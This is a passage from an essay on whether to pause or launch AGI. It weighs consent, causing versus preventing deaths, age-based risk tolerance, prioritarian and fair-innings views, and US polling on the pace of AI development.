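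Giving everyone a veto would prohibit any project that affects many people. But Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that anything weaker leaves individuals unable to opt out and so isn't informed consent in the medical sense. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for at least "a solid majority of the world's population." *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the similar principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. No existing institution could hold a worldwide vote, and about a quarter of the people affected are under 15.

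Scientists have taken a risk of this kind on everyone's behalf before. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They judged it very unlikely, and the test went ahead in secret, so nobody outside the project could object beforehand. Häggström quotes a 1946 report by three of the physicists that called further work "highly desirable," but by then the test had already shown that the atmosphere was safe.

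### Causing deaths and delaying cures

People would also die because of a pause they hadn't agreed to. If one frightened person could veto a launch, it would seem fair to let one dying person veto a pause, but both vetoes couldn't be honored. Anyone who raises the consent objection therefore has to explain why launching needs permission and waiting doesn't. The usual answer is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

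The law mostly holds people liable for harm they cause, not for harm they fail to prevent. A man can sue a factory whose chemicals gave him cancer, but he can't sue everyone who might have found a cure sooner. This distinction is fairly clear for a company deciding whether to launch AGI, because a launch might kill people, while holding back would leave them with diseases the company didn't cause.

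A government that bans AGI is in a different position because it keeps other people from helping, like the gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Drug regulation is the closest real case. American regulators keep unapproved drugs from patients, some of whom die waiting. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to such drugs, even if they accept the danger. In 2018 Congress let some of them try drugs that had passed an initial safety trial. These drugs mainly endangered the patients who took them. If a government may withhold a treatment from a dying person who accepts the risk, it has a stronger case for withholding AGI, which could kill billions of people who haven't accepted the risk. But drug trials normally end within years, so the comparison supports a pause for testing much better than an indefinite halt.

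Someone who accepts the distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one can include it in the crude count. If a death caused by AI is three times as bad as one that a delay fails to prevent, a year's delay is worthwhile once it cuts extinction risk by about 0.25 percentage points, instead of 0.76. Developers should still launch eventually if the risk falls far enough, unless causing a death is so much worse that no number of saved lives could make up for it.

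Both sides can cite human rights law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the right to life as the starting point for a duty to regulate AI that threatens human existence. It also says that using AI might sometimes be the preferred way to protect people's rights.

### How age changes the bet

In recent American life tables, about 60% of 80-year-olds die within ten years, compared with about 1% of 20-year-olds. Suppose AGI would immediately give everyone who survived its launch another 1,400 years, and each person wanted only to live as long as possible. Let D be a person's chance of dying during a ten-year delay, w the years they can expect to live during it, x the extinction risk today and y the risk after the delay. They should prefer an immediate launch if

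(1 − x) × 1,400 > (1 − D) × (1 − y) × 1,400 + w

The table shows the highest risk each person should accept to avoid the delay.

| | 80-year-old | 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying during the delay | 60% | 1% |
| Acceptable risk today if waiting would remove it all | About 60% | About 0.3% |
| Acceptable risk today if waiting would halve it | About 74% | About 0.6% |

The 20-year-old's limit is below 1% because even with a cure, about 0.7% of young adults would die within ten years.

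The 80-year-old's limit depends more on how much she wants a very long life. If 1,400 years were worth only as much to her as 30 years now, she should accept a risk of up to about 37% when waiting would eliminate it.

Few people are in her position, since only about 2% of the world's population is 80 or older. The median age is a little over 30, and an American of that age has about a 2% chance of dying within ten years. The limit for that person is just over 1% if waiting would remove the risk.

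A self-interested majority could therefore vote for a pause that causes more deaths than it prevents. On Barnett's figures, a ten-year pause that lowered extinction risk by four percentage points would save fewer lives than it lost. But most people would have a better chance of a long life with the pause, because the deaths during it would be concentrated among the old. Requiring majority consent would protect most people from a gamble they didn't want, but it would leave the old and the sick worse off.

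### Priority for the worst off

Bostrom argues that this minority deserves extra weight. He writes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want AGI sooner. Those whose lives are going badly have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick are less able to wait for better odds. On a prioritarian view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A government that took this view would launch earlier than one that weighed everyone's benefits equally.

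Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, so they are not better placed to wait for AGI. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average years remaining is smaller because of the difference in age.

Bostrom also asks how a person's age should affect how badly off we think they are. He rejects counting the years someone has already lived, which would favor the young. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim just for having lived fewer years so far.

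He finds it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans, which again favors developing AGI sooner. He suggests that in rich countries, people around 80 may have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and people much older than 80 have already lived longer.

But that comparison is based on how long people would live without AGI. A five-year-old killed by a failed launch would have a much shorter life than an 80-year-old who died during a pause. A prioritarian who judges people by how their lives turn out, rather than by their prospects, has a strong reason to prevent that. The argument also depends on the poor getting the treatments soon after the rich, which didn't happen with HIV drugs.

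Giving older people's lives extra weight changes the crude count only moderately. Nearly three in five deaths worldwide occur at 65 or older, although only about one person in ten is in that age group. If the lives of people 65 or older counted double, a year's delay would have to lower extinction risk by about 1.1 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.76.

### Whether seventy years are enough

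Many people find a death at 85 sad but a death at 25 tragic. Bioethicists have turned this intuition into the "fair innings" argument, which John Harris discussed in a 1985 book and the health economist Alan Williams developed in 1997. It holds that everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan, perhaps 70 years, and that people who haven't had one should come first when doctors can't save everybody.

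The fair innings argument supports accepting some deaths among the old to protect the young from extinction. But roughly half of the people who die each year are under 70, so a pause would also deprive many people of their fair innings. Harris himself gave an opposing argument, that anyone who wants to go on living loses the same thing by dying, which is the rest of their life.

Bostrom distinguishes fair innings from a stronger view that he calls the "full cup." Under fair innings, a person's fair share of life depends on what is normal, so it would presumably grow if people normally lived to 500. On the full-cup view, years after about 70 add little to a person's life, however long other people live. AGI would then be worth less, the young would have more to lose from a failed launch, and the best delay would be significantly longer. If deaths after 70 didn't count at all, a year's delay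 would need to lower extinction risk by only about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Bostrom replies that people who hold the full-cup view confuse old age with the illness, pain and loneliness that often accompany it now. Someone who was healthy again at 80, with friends who could also expect to live for centuries, might have as much to look forward to as a child. Even now, many old people want more time. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds said that if they had a year left, they would give up at most one month of it for excellent health. People asked to decide for them underestimated how much they valued the time. This suggests that others may be wrong when they judge that old people have lived long enough, although wanting another year at 80 doesn't show that someone wants another thousand.

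Very long lives could harm other people, which is a more serious objection than the unbearable boredom that the philosopher Bernard Williams thought an endless life would bring. A bored person could decline further treatment, but the subjects of a dictator who never aged would have no such choice. Death removes dictators, founders who won't give up control of their companies, and professors who keep rivals out of their fields. Economists found that after eminent life scientists died young, outsiders published more in those scientists' fields.

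Societies have ways to replace people in power without waiting for them to die, such as term limits, retirement ages and inheritance taxes. It would be perverse to let billions of people die to get rid of a few hundred rulers. But some rulers can ignore term limits, and old age eventually removes even them. Anyone who wants to end aging should therefore want better ways to remove rulers before aging is defeated. That could justify some preparation during a pause, but hardly a delay in which people keep dying of aging for decades.

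### What people say they want

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% said so, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that month, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most expected it to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

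Support for stronger measures depends on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by a think tank, tested the same temporary ban against two different options. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* comes from a group that campaigns for a prohibition. The other polls in the table appeared in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*

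| Poll | Sample | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
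| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | "Immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favor |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023, in Vox | 1,118 Americans | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% agreed |

Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose safety standards instead. The results are good evidence that Americans want restrictions, but not that most prefer a halt. Mandatory standards could still amount to a halt, however. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and nobody knows how long that would take.

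If people answered out of self-interest, older people should favor faster AI development more than younger people do. Some polls fit this. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 70% of people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll said AI is developing too fast, compared with 60% of those 60 and over. The Fox News poll also found more support for a slower pace among the young.

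Other polls show the opposite. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a Harris poll in which 91% of baby boomers and 74% of Generation Z preferred slower development that got things right. These questions didn't mention a cure for aging, and many respondents were probably thinking about jobs or misinformation, so we can't infer much from their answers about what older people would choose if AGI could extend their lives.

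Fewer people want a much longer life than Bostrom's models might suggest. When the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults in 2013 about treatments that would slow aging and let people live to at least 120, 56% said they wouldn't want them and 38% said they would. About two-thirds thought most other people would want them. But Donner and colleagues found in 2015 that most Americans they surveyed wanted to live to 120 or longer if they could stay healthy.

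None of these polls asked what risk of extinction people would accept for a chance at a much longer life, and no published survey seems to have done so. The AI Policy Institute says researchers have rarely measured public preferences on AI regulation against the trade-offs. A useful survey would give people a specific choice, such as between launching AGI now with a 10% chance that everyone dies and waiting ten years to reduce that chance to 5% while their older relatives go without a cure. It would also have to reach people outside the United States, who make up about 96% of those affected.
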